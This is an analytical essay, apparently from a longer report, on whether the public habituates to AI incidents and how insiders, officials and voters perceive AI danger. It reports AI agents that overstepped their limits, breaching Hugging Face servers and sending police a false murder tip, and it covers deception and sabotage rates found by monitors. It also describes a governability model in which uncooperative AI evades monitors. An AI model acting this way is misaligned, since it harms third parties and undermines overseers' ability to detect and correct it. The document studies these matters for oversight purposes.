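People may react less to each new AI incident because they have seen similar ones before. This effect, called habituation, depends on the number of incidents, whereas a news cycle fades with time. Four processes can look like habituation, and each starts from a different experience.

| Process | What people see | What they conclude | What they do next time |
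|---|---|---|---|
| Distrust after false alarms | A warning, but no disaster | The warnings are unreliable | Delay or ignore the next warning |
| Reassurance from near misses | A dangerous event that does little harm | The defenses work | Take more risk |
| Normalization of deviance | A fault that keeps appearing without causing a failure | The fault is acceptable | Allow a slightly worse one |
| Shifting baseline | Unusual events that keep happening | This is normal | Stop remarking on them |

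### Distrust after false alarms

American forecasters have issued about three false tornado warnings for every correct one. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, Simmons and Sutter (2009) compared tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 in areas with different false-alarm ratios, the share of warnings that no tornado followed. Other things being equal, a ratio one standard deviation higher raised expected deaths by 12–29% and injuries by 14–32%. The most likely explanation is that people ignored warnings more often where the ratio was higher, but the study didn't measure how people responded to warnings.

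Another tornado study, *Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019), found no such effect. In the southeastern United States, a county's actual false-alarm ratio did not predict whether its residents took protective action. Residents overestimated the warnings' accuracy, and their guesses about the false-alarm ratio did not correlate with the real one, so false alarms they hadn't noticed could hardly have reduced their trust.

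Nautilus describes repeated alarms in Carnation, a small town in Washington state. Each time the siren sounded, the mayor drove to the evacuation site and found that nobody else was coming. One resident said she would probably still feel a rush of panic, but would wait to find out whether the alarm was real.

*The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2015) tested the effect in an experiment where students played the manager of a road crew on 60 winter nights. Salting the roads cost $1,000, and leaving them unsalted on a freezing night cost $5,000, so salting made sense whenever the chance of a freeze was above 20%. The students were split into groups, and a computer aid recommended salting at a different chance of a freeze for each group.

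| Chance of freezing at which the aid recommended salt | Nights it recommended salt | False alarms | Freezes missed, out of 18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 56 | 68% | 0 |
| 20% | 45 | 64% | 2 |
| 30% | 30 | 60% | 6 |
| 40% | 15 | 53% | 11 |

The students made worse decisions with the highest and lowest false-alarm rates, but a slight reduction in false alarms made no significant difference. Even the lowest false-alarm rate was above half, so the experiment did not test how people treat an aid that is usually right. Showing the students the probability of a freeze alongside the advice improved their decisions and made them more willing to follow the advice.

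The aid gave false alarms 64% of the time even at the best possible threshold. Warnings about AI catastrophe should be wrong even more often. With the 10% threshold from the earlier example, where missing a danger was nine times as bad as a false alarm, some of a regulator's warnings would have a 90% chance of being false. If the regulator stated the probability in advance, it would be harder for people to treat each quiet year as proof that the regulator was wrong.

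People could already count at least one warning about AI as a false alarm. In February 2019, OpenAI withheld the full version of its language model GPT-2 because people might misuse it. It released the full version that November, after finding no strong evidence that people had misused the smaller ones.

### Reassurance from near misses

In a near miss, the danger is real but luck prevents most of the harm. In experiments published in 2008, the management researchers Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley asked people to judge the manager of a fictional space mission. The manager made the same decisions in every version, but the mission succeeded, failed, or survived a problem through luck. People rated the lucky manager almost as highly as the successful one and well above the one whose mission failed.

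In another of their experiments, people drove a simulated Mars rover and decided whether to keep going when a storm might damage it. Those who knew the rover had come through earlier storms unharmed were more likely to drive on, although everyone had the same figures for the chance of damage.

A harmless incident can justify more worry. Suppose an official thinks a company's safeguards are equally likely to be strong or weak. With strong safeguards, there is a 5% chance of an incident in a given month, and 90% of incidents are harmless. With weak safeguards, the chance of an incident is 40%, and half are harmless. If a harmless incident occurs, Bayes' rule raises the probability of weak safeguards from 50% to 82%. An official who considers only that the incident was harmless, and forgets that strong safeguards would probably have prevented it, will lower that probability to 36%.

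In 2012, Tinsley, Dillon and Matthew Cronin reported that people took more risk when they saw a near miss as a disaster that did not happen, but more precautions when they saw it as a disaster that almost happened. How officials and journalists describe an AI incident could therefore matter as much as the number of past incidents.

### Accepting faults inside an organization

The sociologist Diane Vaughan introduced the term "normalization of deviance" in a 1996 book on the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*, based on NASA's records and interviews. Seals in a booster rocket failed during a cold launch in January 1986, and all seven astronauts died.

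Engineers first found hot-gas damage to a space shuttle booster seal in 1981. The design did not allow for any such damage, but the shuttle had flown safely, so they concluded there was enough margin to continue. Each later case then looked acceptable compared with earlier ones. By the time of the Challenger accident, engineers had found damage in the joints between booster segments on seven of the 23 earlier flights whose boosters they had recovered.

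Vaughan argued that NASA's staff had mostly followed the rules before the Challenger disaster, although people often use her term "normalization of deviance" to mean gradual rule-breaking. Staff documented the O-ring damage, analyzed it and approved each flight through the official process. An AI company could likewise complete every required review while its idea of an acceptable incident slowly changed.

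*Challenger* is a single case that researchers chose because it ended in disaster. Engineers also accept many faults that are harmless, and researchers rarely study those. The case is good evidence that normalization can happen, but it doesn't show how often an organization that tolerates a fault is making a mistake.

### A shifting idea of what is normal

Whole populations can also get used to something without anyone approving it. In a 2019 study, the environmental economist Frances Moore and colleagues compared more than 2 billion Twitter posts with local temperatures across the continental United States. People posted more about the weather when temperatures were unusual for their county and time of year, but they posted less about such temperatures once they had recurred for a few years. Their idea of normal weather seemed to be based on the weather of roughly two to eight years earlier.

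The researchers also measured the emotional tone of the posts and found that extreme temperatures still made it more negative after people had stopped remarking on the temperatures, which suggests that people had not become more comfortable. A forecaster who counted only posts about the weather could have wrongly concluded that people had adapted.

A shifting baseline can hide a steady trend indefinitely. Suppose people compare each AI incident with a typical one from a year earlier, and severity doubles every four months. Each incident will seem eight times as bad as normal, even after two years, when incidents are 64 times as severe as at the start. If severity began to double every two months, incidents would eventually seem 64 times as bad as normal. People with a shifting baseline may notice when danger starts growing faster but miss how high it has already risen.

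Weather is an imperfect comparison because people experience it every day. Most people know about AI incidents only from the news, and a few incidents a year may not be enough to establish a baseline.

### The AI incidents of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI models taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face. *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) reports that the models ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, obtained credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. In October, Anthropic reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including government ones. In one case, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder.

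| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees agents going online without permission |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI to suspicious activity; staff let the test continue |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the breach without knowing which model was responsible |
| 18 July | Claude sends the false tip |
| 21 July | OpenAI says its models breached Hugging Face |
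| 30 July | Anthropic discloses that its models gained unauthorized access to real systems during tests |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes a technical report on the breach |
| September | OpenAI discloses six cases of unexpected or concerning behavior |
| 28 September | Anthropic discovers the false tip |
| 7 October | Anthropic tells the police |
| 9 October | Anthropic and the police make the tip public |

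The dates for the Hugging Face disclosures come from Willison's *OpenAI's accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened* (2026). The dates for the tip come from The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026).

Before the breach, one team at OpenAI had seen agents break the rules, and a month later staff decided that an alert did not justify stopping the test. OpenAI acknowledged that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led to a faster response. These events resemble normalization of deviance, but they are an example of it only if the earlier sightings made staff more tolerant of rule-breaking. The people on call in June may not have known about those sightings, in which case the problem was poor communication.

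The Philadelphia case involved a different problem, a delay in detection and reporting. Anthropic took 72 days to discover the tip and another nine to tell the police, who called the delay "unacceptable". The police website had marked the tip as spam, and Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the department learned of it only when Anthropic got in touch. People could not have become used to the incident during that time because nobody had noticed it. In a model, this is an information delay of 81 days for the police and 83 for the public. People can still react at full strength to delayed news, whereas habituated people react weakly even to fresh news.

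The false-alarm studies apply to neither case, since both incidents really happened. The near-miss studies are more relevant. Anthropic said the incidents in its October report "had minimal real-world impact" and were much less severe than those it disclosed earlier. This helps readers judge the harm, but they could wrongly take it as evidence that the safeguards worked.

### Whether people are reacting less

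Long before these incidents, some writers expected the public to get used to AI misbehavior. In August 2025, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* described the response to earlier warning signs, such as models trying to escape in laboratory tests, as "a collective shrug". It predicted that slightly more determined attempts would not be news, and that more competent attempts after that would be an old story.

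The Hugging Face breach made the news, and concern grew for weeks afterwards. *The Pacing of the Frontier*, a commentary from August 2026, says many people became far more alarmed as they learned the details. It reprints a letter in which Senator Bernie Sanders cited the breach and demanded that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta pause AI development. Sabin reports that Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI and that the company delayed its Astra model. *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (Center for American Progress, 2026) says OpenAI and Anthropic paused training of new models but largely resumed it after strengthening their safeguards.

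Companies also became more willing to look for incidents. In Sanders's account, Anthropic and Meta found their own cases through internal reviews after OpenAI's disclosure. In October, Anthropic responded to incidents it considered minor by turning off internet access for all its internal tests of Claude. These are signs of sensitization, at least inside the companies, meaning that reactions grow stronger with repetition.

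This evidence doesn't show whether public reactions are weakening, because no available dataset compares news coverage or public concern across incidents while adjusting for severity. If the false tip got a fifth as much coverage as the Hugging Face breach, for example, people might have become used to such incidents, or they might have judged correctly that a false tip marked as spam was less serious. Searching more thoroughly for incidents also turns up more minor ones, so average coverage per incident could fall even if people still reacted as strongly to serious ones.

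Researchers could test whether people get used to repeated incidents by asking a panel to rate the severity of each incident without knowing its date, then comparing incidents with similar ratings. They would need many more incidents than 2026 has provided. They should also measure opinion as well as coverage, since people may stop talking about a danger that still worries them.

### What a warning event needs

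In August 2026, researchers who favor halting frontier AI development set out a framework for judging whether a warning event would lead to effective action. The event has to be plausible, sudden, and surprising, come early enough for people to respond, and make a strong impression. It also has to appear to be the work of AI, turn people against further AI development, and occur when advocates have a workable policy ready.

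Suddenness matters because people adjust to gradual change. The framework's example is armed robots. Ukrainian forces have used robots to capture a position without infantry, but people have treated each such advance as defense-industry news. However, gradual evidence can also change behavior. Smoking kills slowly, yet the share of American adults who smoke fell from about 42% in 1965 to under 15% by the early 2020s. That took more than half a century, though, so suddenness may matter mainly when there is little time to respond.

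Repeated cyberattacks are weak warnings because they no longer surprise people. It is partly rational to react less to them. Suppose a skeptic thought there was a 2% chance that an AI model would break into another company this year, while someone worried about AI put it at 40%. The first break-in should multiply the odds in favor of the worried person's view by 20. Both will then expect more break-ins, so a second one of the same kind should change the odds much less. Reacting less is a mistake only if people also give too little weight to what is new about the second incident, such as greater damage or a model acting without instructions.

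Attribution can fail even when the harm is obvious. A cyberattack disrupted water utilities in Minnesota in July 2026, but investigators had not confirmed whether AI played a part. A pandemic would be even harder to trace to a chatbot conversation. The Hugging Face breach met the framework's attribution requirement because OpenAI identified its own models as responsible five days after the breach became public. The framework requires only that people believe AI was responsible, so an event wrongly blamed on AI could also meet the requirement and make perceived danger too high.

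Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, called the Hugging Face breach "by far the most visceral evidence" so far of what losing control of advanced AI could look like, according to the Center for American Progress. Yet in September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent rejected a pause, arguing that China would not pause either.

According to the framework, there may never be a warning event that produces an adequate response. Its list of eight conditions can make this seem more certain than it is. If an event had an independent 70% chance of meeting each condition, it would meet all eight only 6% of the time. But with ten such events, there would be a 45% chance that at least one met all eight, and the conditions are not independent, since a sudden event is also more likely to surprise people. An event might also succeed without meeting every condition. The choice of conditions and the grading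 of possible events were matters of judgment, and the framework was not tested on a large set of past disasters. Under the framework, it is also possible that several smaller events, together with imperfect policies, might achieve what no single event could.

### Two ways to model habituation

A forecaster can make each new incident count for less than the one before. If incident number n has severity sₙ, and each incident gets d times the weight of the previous one, total concern after n incidents is

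s₁ + d·s₂ + d²·s₃ + … + dⁿ⁻¹·sₙ.

Suppose d is 0.7 and the government responds when the total reaches 4. Incidents of severity 1 will never trigger a response, because the total cannot exceed 1/(1 − 0.7), about 3.3. Without habituation, the fourth incident would trigger a response.

Alternatively, the forecaster can raise the trigger threshold. The government then responds to incident n only if

sₙ ≥ θ(1 + r)ⁿ⁻¹,

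where θ (theta) is the original threshold and r is the proportion by which each incident raises it. This version considers incidents one at a time, so small ones never add up to a response. The table uses θ = 4 and r = 20%, and shows which incident triggers a response.

| Severity of incidents | Total concern, no habituation | Total concern, falling weight | Single incident, fixed threshold | Single incident, rising threshold |
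|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 1 | 4th | Never | Never | Never |
| Five of severity 1, then one of 8 | 4th | 6th | 6th | Never |
| Starts at 0.25 and doubles each time | 5th | 6th | 5th | 7th |

In the last row, if an incident occurs every four months, the falling weight delays the response by four months and the rising threshold delays it by eight. In the earlier example, where danger doubled every four months and the regulator had 12 months of warning, the regulator would have eight months left with the falling weight and four with the rising threshold.

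If people come to believe that each incident reveals less about the danger, a model can represent this with a falling weight in the observation equation. If they still see the danger but demand a worse incident before acting, the response function needs a rising threshold instead. The rover experiment fits the falling weight better, because near misses made people feel safer. The Carnation resident still expected to feel panic but would wait before leaving, which fits a rising threshold. For AI, separate survey questions about how dangerous people think it is and which restrictions they would support could help distinguish the two.

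Both versions should distinguish between different kinds of AI incidents. In psychology experiments, habituated reactions usually recover after a break, and an unfamiliar stimulus can restore them. With d = 0.7, the sixth similar incident has a weight of 0.17. If a quiet year restored half the lost weight, the weight would rise to 0.58. An AI attack on a power grid might get close to full weight even after a dozen break-ins at software companies.

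The values of d and r for AI incidents are unknown, so forecasters should also try d = 1 (no habituation) and values above 1 (growing concern). With d = 1.4, the third incident of severity 1 would trigger a response.

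## Differences between what insiders, officials and the public perceive

Anthropic's staff had been using Claude Mythos Preview for a month before the press revealed that it existed. No single number could have described how dangerous society thought AI was then, because the people who knew about the model were mostly not the people who could regulate it. Insiders see the newest systems, officials see what developers and government testers show them, and most voters know AI from chatbots and the news. These groups also have different powers, since a chief executive can delay one company's model but only a government can stop every company it regulates.

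### Averages and single deciders

A forecaster can give each group its own perceived danger, P₁, P₂ and so on, and a weight for its influence. With three groups, caution becomes

C(t) = f(w₁P₁(t) + w₂P₂(t) + w₃P₃(t)),

where the weights add up to 1. An average like this suits a response that builds up from many separate decisions, such as total spending on AI safety. When one actor, k, makes the decision, only that actor's perception counts:

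C(t) = f(Pₖ(t)).

In the earlier example, danger doubled every four months, the trigger was three doublings below the critical level, and perfect information gave 12 months of warning. Now suppose company insiders perceive all of the danger, the regulator perceives half of it, and voters perceive a quarter.

| Whose perception sets off the response | Share of true danger perceived | Delay | Warning time left |
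|---|---|---|---|
| Insiders | 100% | None | 12 months |
| Average of all three, equal weights | 58% | 3.1 months | 8.9 months |
| Regulator | 50% | 4 months | 8 months |
| Voters | 25% | 8 months | 4 months |

If all three groups have to agree, the response waits for the least worried, so the last row applies.

An average can also predict a response that nobody would make. Suppose insiders panic and estimate the danger at three times its true level. The average rises to 1.25 times the true level, so the modeled response comes more than a month early. But if the regulator makes the decision and still estimates the danger at half its true level, the response is as late as before.

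The US government's June 2026 order on frontier AI came close to the single-decider case. Crowell & Moring's *Executive Order Creates Voluntary Regulatory Regime of Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that President Trump planned to sign a draft on 21 May, held off over concerns that it would "get in the way of" American competitiveness, and signed a similar order on 2 June. A model based on average opinion would have missed that 12-day delay. Since the stated concern was competitiveness, the delay belongs in the response function and is weak evidence of how dangerous the president thought AI was.

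### What each group expects AI to do

In August 2026, Anthropic asked its own staff and a sample of US adults mostly the same questions about AI. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) found that the two groups largely agreed on what AI could already do but expected very different futures.

| | US adults | Anthropic staff |
|---|---|---|
| Expect AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 | 39% | 91% |
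| Think AI could handle four-fifths or more of their present job by 2030 | 5% of workers | Over half |
| Say AI cuts a task to a quarter of the time or less | 26% of those who use AI at work | 59% |

In both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and the link was about equally strong. The groups therefore seem to reason similarly about jobs but start from different beliefs about what AI will be able to do.

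Daily experience may explain part of the difference. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August, AI agents were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. But even insiders can't see everything, because a non-technical employee would need half the work week just to read what their own agents produced.

The survey doesn't show that the staff are right. People who expect rapid progress are more likely to take a job at an AI company, and employees have reasons to believe in their company's product. *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (박정환, 2026), a Korean summary of the report, also describes flaws in the comparison. The 10,980 adults came from an online panel that people choose to join, and they could answer "don't know", while the 1,334 staff could only skip a question. Between 12% and 21% of adults chose "don't know", depending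 on the question, and the researchers left them out. Counting them would lower the 39% to between 31% and 34%. When the pollster asked again in September, the figure had risen from 39% to 44%.

A panel with no ties to one company shows a similar gap in expectations. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports on a survey from April and May 2026 that asked when AI would complete, with 80% success, software tasks that take a human expert eight hours. The survey also asked about AI's overall effect on the United States over 20 years.

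| Group | Median date for eight-hour tasks | Expect a positive effect |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 2028 | 69.8% |
| AI experts | 2030 | 57.5% |
| Public | 2037 | 42.0% |

The public's view also changed least. On a ten-point scale of AI's likely importance by 2040, superforecasters had raised their average estimate by 0.39 points since the previous summer, experts by 0.20 and the public by 0.07.

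### Expecting less and worrying more

The public in this panel expected the slowest progress and was also the least positive about the results. How capable people expect AI to become is therefore a poor measure of how dangerous they think it is. An engineer may expect extremely powerful AI soon but think companies can control it, and a voter may think even much weaker AI will do a lot of harm.

Suppose each person's perceived danger is the capability they expect multiplied by the chance they think it will lead to disaster. An engineer who expects a capability of 8 and a 5% chance of disaster gets 0.4, while a voter who expects a capability of 2 and a 40% chance gets 0.8. The voter perceives twice as much danger despite expecting a quarter of the capability. A forecaster who turned the 39% and 91% directly into values of P would rank these two people in the wrong order.

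The Pew Research Center has found the same contrast between a worried public and optimistic AI experts. Eileen Yam, its director of science and society research, discussed the findings with the podcaster Robert Wiblin. His summary lists fears that AI will erode human abilities and that nobody can control it.

Voters also support regulation. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI Topline* reports that in February and March 2026, 65% of 1,330 US adults said government had done too little to regulate AI. In the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority*, 84% of 1,007 likely voters agreed that Congress should make sure someone addresses the risk of losing control of AI. However, respondents give up nothing by agreeing with such a statement, and support for oversight in the same poll ranged from 59% to 78% depending on the wording.

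These answers combine perceived danger with willingness to act, since someone can want more regulation without thinking AI is very dangerous. In the Annenberg survey, even among the people most positive about AI, 43% thought government had done too little, although that group had only 84 members.

### What officials believe

Some officials already perceive a great deal of danger. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 111 national security practitioners, 87% of whom worked or had worked for the US government. Their median estimate of the chance that AI would operate outside human control within ten years was 33%, though the middle half of answers ran from 15% to 75%. Of those who gave both an estimate of the risk of catastrophe and the level they considered acceptable, 61% put the risk at or above that level.

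The survey ended on 15 July, a day before Hugging Face disclosed the breach by OpenAI's models, so the answers were not a reaction to it. The researchers recruited through professional networks and sent 350 invitations. More than 93% of participants had already worked on AI policy, risk or strategy, and people who worry about AI were probably more likely to accept. The 33% is therefore good evidence that serious concern exists inside the national security community, but a poor estimate of what a typical official thinks.

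Groups can also seem to perceive AI differently because they use different definitions. In this survey, 63% expected "AGI-like" systems by 2032, whereas the median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute panel gave 2050 for artificial general intelligence, assuming it arrives this century. The panel's definition required AI to outperform professionals at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labor.

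Evidence about legislators is thinner. For *What Washington Says About AGI*, a forum post from January 2026, the author had Claude search for public statements on AI by every member of Congress and had another model score them. According to the narrated version from LessWrong (Curated & Popular) (2026), Claude found no substantial quotes from 151 members, and awareness of artificial general intelligence was "not widespread". The author calls the method noisy, and members who say nothing in public may still be worried.

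Legislators who do worry about AI may have different dangers in mind. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026), an article on the website of Rep. Dave Min's office, describes a congressional discussion that April. One member feared that federal workers were giving chatbots sensitive data, another asked about pornographic images of real people, and a third worried that a model might refuse on moral grounds to let the military use lethal force. Making AI more willing to follow orders would address the third concern but could increase the danger from misuse. A single P for Congress would combine these fears as if they all called for the same response.

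Officials also have some firsthand experience. Axios' *AI use surges among policymakers* (2026) reports that six in ten US policymakers use AI at least once a day, most often for background research and for writing. They may notice from this use that AI is improving, but they learn little about whether a model could hack a power company by seeing it draft good memos.

### Early access for governments

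Government testers can see much more of what AI models can do than ordinary users can. The UK AI Security Institute ran its Zero Energy test on OpenAI's models with their cyber safeguards turned off, which ordinary users cannot do. The institute informed the public and other governments by publishing the results.

Crowell & Moring explain that the voluntary US program under Executive Order 14409 asks developers to submit certain advanced models to a group of federal agencies 30 days before release. Mondaq's *New executive order sets voluntary framework for AI oversight and cybersecurity* attributes the government's change of direction to models that could find and exploit serious software flaws on their own, including Claude Mythos. If so, a government that had resisted AI regulation went from Anthropic's announcement of Mythos to a signed order in eight weeks, including the 12 days after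 the president withdrew the first draft.

The benefit of the 30-day review depends on which release it precedes. If the order had already applied to Mythos Preview, a review starting 30 days before Anthropic gave the model to partners would have begun on 8 March, only 12 days after staff started using it and 18 days before the leak. A review starting 30 days before the public release of Fable 5 would have begun on 10 May, 75 days after internal use started.

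Early access removes part of the information delay for officials. If internal capability doubles every four months and public models are two months behind, the public sees 71% of the best internal model's capability. An official who gets access a month earlier than the public sees 84%, provided the company takes part and the official's tests bring out everything the model can do.

President Trump's executive order encourages early access without requiring it, and expressly rules out a mandatory license or approval before release (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026), so an agency that finds a serious danger cannot use the order to stop a release. The government can still use other powers, as it did when it imposed export controls on Fable 5. According to Steptoe's *President Trump issues executive order on advanced AI review*, the order also leaves "covered frontier models" undefined. The order focuses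 on cybersecurity, so officials could learn a lot about a model's hacking ability but little about its usefulness for biological weapons.

Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* mentions a classified benchmarking process. Secrecy keeps attackers from learning which tests a model passed, but it could also leave most of Congress and the public unaware of a danger that a few agencies understand well. Those agencies may also have too few testers. The practitioners Tkeshelashvili and colleagues surveyed agreed that the US government lacked dedicated, independent capacity to test AI systems. They also said that no institution had a procedure for acting on a sign that humans were losing control.

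### When a developer's warning carries information

Developers could teach officials and voters much of what they don't know, if officials and voters knew when to believe them. A developer may warn about its model because the model is dangerous, because the warning makes the product sound powerful, or because it wants rules that hurt its rivals. It may call a model safe to win customers or avoid regulation. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) describes Anthropic as a company built around the fear that AI could end humanity and now worth $1 trillion on the stock market.

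Anthropic surveyed 51,993 Americans in late 2025. LeoDex's *Anthropic Survey* reports that only 15% trusted AI companies to make decisions about AI's development and use, compared with 43% who trusted independent experts. The question was about decisions rather than honesty, but people who don't trust a company to decide will probably also discount its warnings.

An official can use Bayes' rule to work out how much to discount a company's warning. Suppose the official thinks there is a 20% chance that a new model is dangerous, and the company then issues a warning. If the company would have done so 90% of the time whether the model was dangerous or safe, the likelihood ratio is 0.9/0.9 = 1, and the official should still put the chance of danger at 20%.

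| What the company does | Chance if the model is dangerous | Chance if it is safe | Official's belief afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warns, as it would either way | 90% | 90% | 20% |
| Warns, somewhat more readily if the danger is real | 90% | 60% | 27% |
| Warns, rarely without cause | 90% | 10% | 69% |
| Gives up a year of sales | 40% | 5% | 67% |

In the first row, the warning is also no reason to think the model is safe. Someone who says "they are only hyping their product, so there is nothing to worry about" has lowered the 20% without evidence.

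The first and third rows could describe two officials listening to the same speech. They began with the same belief, but one ends at 20% and the other at 69% because they disagree about the company's motives. A public warning can therefore widen the differences between groups. No number of further warnings of the same kind will persuade the first official.

Actions that hurt a company's business are more convincing because a company with a safe model has less reason to take them. Withholding a model reduces sales but can bring publicity, so officials still have to ask how often a company would withhold a harmless one. Employees who risk their jobs to speak, such as those behind the Axios report in November, may also be more credible than a press office. Outside evaluators help most when they would publish a reassuring result as readily as an alarming one.

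### Google DeepMind's two accounts

Insiders can also send conflicting signals. In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress (Decrypt, *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, 2026). AI wrote most of the company's production code, but humans still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and it attributed Gemini 4 Argon's above-trend score to more computing power and organizational investment.

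On 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of Google DeepMind's leaders, gave a different impression in an interview, calling recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's recent gains. The News International reported the interview in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

Both accounts could be true. Suppose a lab's capability index used to rise ten points a year through human work alone. As the easy ideas run out, human work adds only six points a year and AI adds the other four. AI is now a major factor in the gains, even though progress has not sped up. The lab's situation may also have changed between the time the October report's data was collected and the interview.

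Incentives are another possible explanation. A company benefits from saying that AI is not yet accelerating its research if it wants to avoid regulation, and from saying that it is if it competes for customers and investors. If an official thought the October report halved the odds of an acceleration and the interview doubled them, their estimate would end up unchanged.

The October report deserves more weight on whether progress had sped up because it included measurements, but the company chose the index and controlled the data. Outside evaluators could get a better answer by giving similar research projects to teams with and without AI help, and repeating the comparison every few months. If the advantage of the teams with AI grew, that would show AI's contribution was increasing, even if the lab's overall progress looked steady.

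## How existing AI risk models treat perception

Several models of AI risk include someone who has to notice something before acting on it. The most detailed account of noticing is in a 2026 model of AI governability by David Johnston of EleutherAI, a nonprofit AI research group. Johnston asks whether people can stay in control once AI systems do most of the building of their successors. By then, people will depend on AI systems to catch misbehavior, and some of those systems may be misbehaving themselves.

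### Observed and actual misbehavior

Johnston divides the AI labor used to build new AI into cooperative and uncooperative work. Work is uncooperative if a good enough later audit would flag it as misbehavior and it tends to produce the same behavior in the next generation of systems. The true quantity in the model is q, the uncooperative share of this labor. People and cooperative systems create some uncooperative AI by accident, which Johnston calls leakage, and uncooperative systems create more uncooperative systems.

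Three quantities determine how much of the misbehavior people see. Developers have documented some of it without fixing it (b) and have fixed some more (s), while e measures everything that lets misbehavior escape their monitors. The observed share is

O = (b + s)/(b + s + e),

and the misbehavior that developers actually observe is O × q.

In the central estimate, b is 0.44, s is 0.56 and e is 1, so O is 50%. If 5% of AI work is actually uncooperative, developers observe 2.5%. They prevent less than they observe, because they can intercept only the kinds of misbehavior they have already fixed, which make up 28% of the total.

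This resembles the proportional bias described earlier, P = mR, except that the multiplier changes over time. Better monitors raise O, while evasion lowers it. Evasion grows as AI systems take on larger and less familiar tasks, which are harder to check even if no system is hiding anything. It also grows as uncooperative systems try to avoid detection, so more misbehavior can reduce the share of it that people see.

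The observed rate of 2.5% has some empirical support. OpenAI's monitors found deception rates between about 1.6% and 4.8% in different models, and Google DeepMind's auditors found sabotage in 2–3% of simulated coding and research tasks. The 50% value for O is much less certain. Johnston based it on experiments in which monitors caught between 30% and 90% of hidden tasks, and on cybersecurity, where organizations detect about 43% of intrusions themselves. If O is between 30% and 90%, an observed rate of 2.5% means a true rate between 2.8% and 8.3%.

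Johnston measures progress by the amount of AI labor instead of by date. AI labor reaches parity when it contributes as much to AI development as human labor does, and the central estimate puts parity about a year away. In the central run of EleutherAI's model, the uncooperative share passes 10% about 1.4 years after parity and eventually settles near 25%. Johnston uses 10% as a somewhat arbitrary line for high risk.

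Johnston rightly gives these results little weight as predictions. The calculation assumes that all of today's misbehavior spreads to later systems, but most of it does not. If only a tenth spread, the uncooperative share would end up around 1.5%.

### What a low reading is worth

Johnston also ran the model many times with randomly drawn inputs. In 35% of these futures, the uncooperative share ended below 10%, which counts as a good outcome. EleutherAI then tested how well a simple rule, based on whether observed misbehavior was higher than it is today, separated good futures from bad ones.

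| When observers check | Chance of ending well if observed misbehavior is no higher than today | Chance if it is higher |
|---|---|---|
| AI labor equals human labor | 60% | 29% |
| AI labor is five times human labor | 79% | 22% |

A high reading at parity lowers the chance of ending well by only six percentage points because most futures produce a high reading. For 35% of all futures to end well, about four-fifths of futures must give a high reading and one-fifth a low one. A high reading would therefore occur in about two-thirds of the futures that end well, and a low reading in about an eighth of those that end badly.

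By the time AI labor is five times human labor, the alarm sounds in only about half of the good futures and misses about 7% of the bad ones. But if AI labor doubles every five months, as Johnston assumes, this better reading comes almost a year after parity. A regulator who waited for it would be too late in the fastest quarter of the futures that end with more than 20% of AI labor uncooperative, because those pass 20% within about five months of parity.

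AI development may be unsafe even if its record stays clean indefinitely. For every sampled future that ended well, Johnston found one that ended badly in which the rate of observed misbehavior was always within two percentage points of the rate in the good one. This can happen because people see only the product of O and q. Developers would observe a 2.5% rate whether they caught half of a 5% rate or a tenth of a 25% rate.

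Evidence of misbehavior can be more conclusive than evidence of good behavior. If monitors correctly identify 20% of AI work as uncooperative, the true share must be at least 20%. In about a third of the sampled futures, the rate of observed misbehavior at parity differed by more than one percentage point from the rate in every good future.

The model formalizes Carlsmith's worry about hidden danger, but it also suggests a limit to it. New uncooperative systems have to operate for a while before they can develop better ways to hide, so a sudden rise in misbehavior is usually visible. If monitors catch only 10% of misbehavior, an increase in the true rate from 5% to 50% still raises the observed rate from 0.5% to 5%. A slow increase is more dangerous in this respect because evasion can improve at the same pace.

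EleutherAI's plain-language guide to the model, *When AI builds AI, will we maintain control?*, argues that a deceptive system could distort the record of observed misbehavior more easily than it could change the rates at which misbehavior leaks and spreads. That is plausible, but Johnston estimates leakage partly from the observed record, so a distorted record would distort the forecast even if the underlying rates stayed the same.

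### Re-auditing older models

Johnston's proposed remedy is to retest old models with new audits. An old model's ability to evade detection stays fixed while the audits improve, so the share of its misbehavior that they detect should rise toward 100%. If successive audits of one model found misbehavior in 2.5%, 4%, 4.8% and then 5% of its work, and later audits found no more, the true rate would be about 5% and the first audit would have detected half of the misbehavior. Developers could then measure a perception gap directly, though only for older models.

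Anthropic's published model reports provide a first test of the risk model. They include scores from Petri, a tool for automated alignment audits, and Anthropic has rescored some AI models with newer versions of Petri. EleutherAI found that the newer audits tended to give the same AI model a worse score for misaligned behavior, as the risk model predicts.

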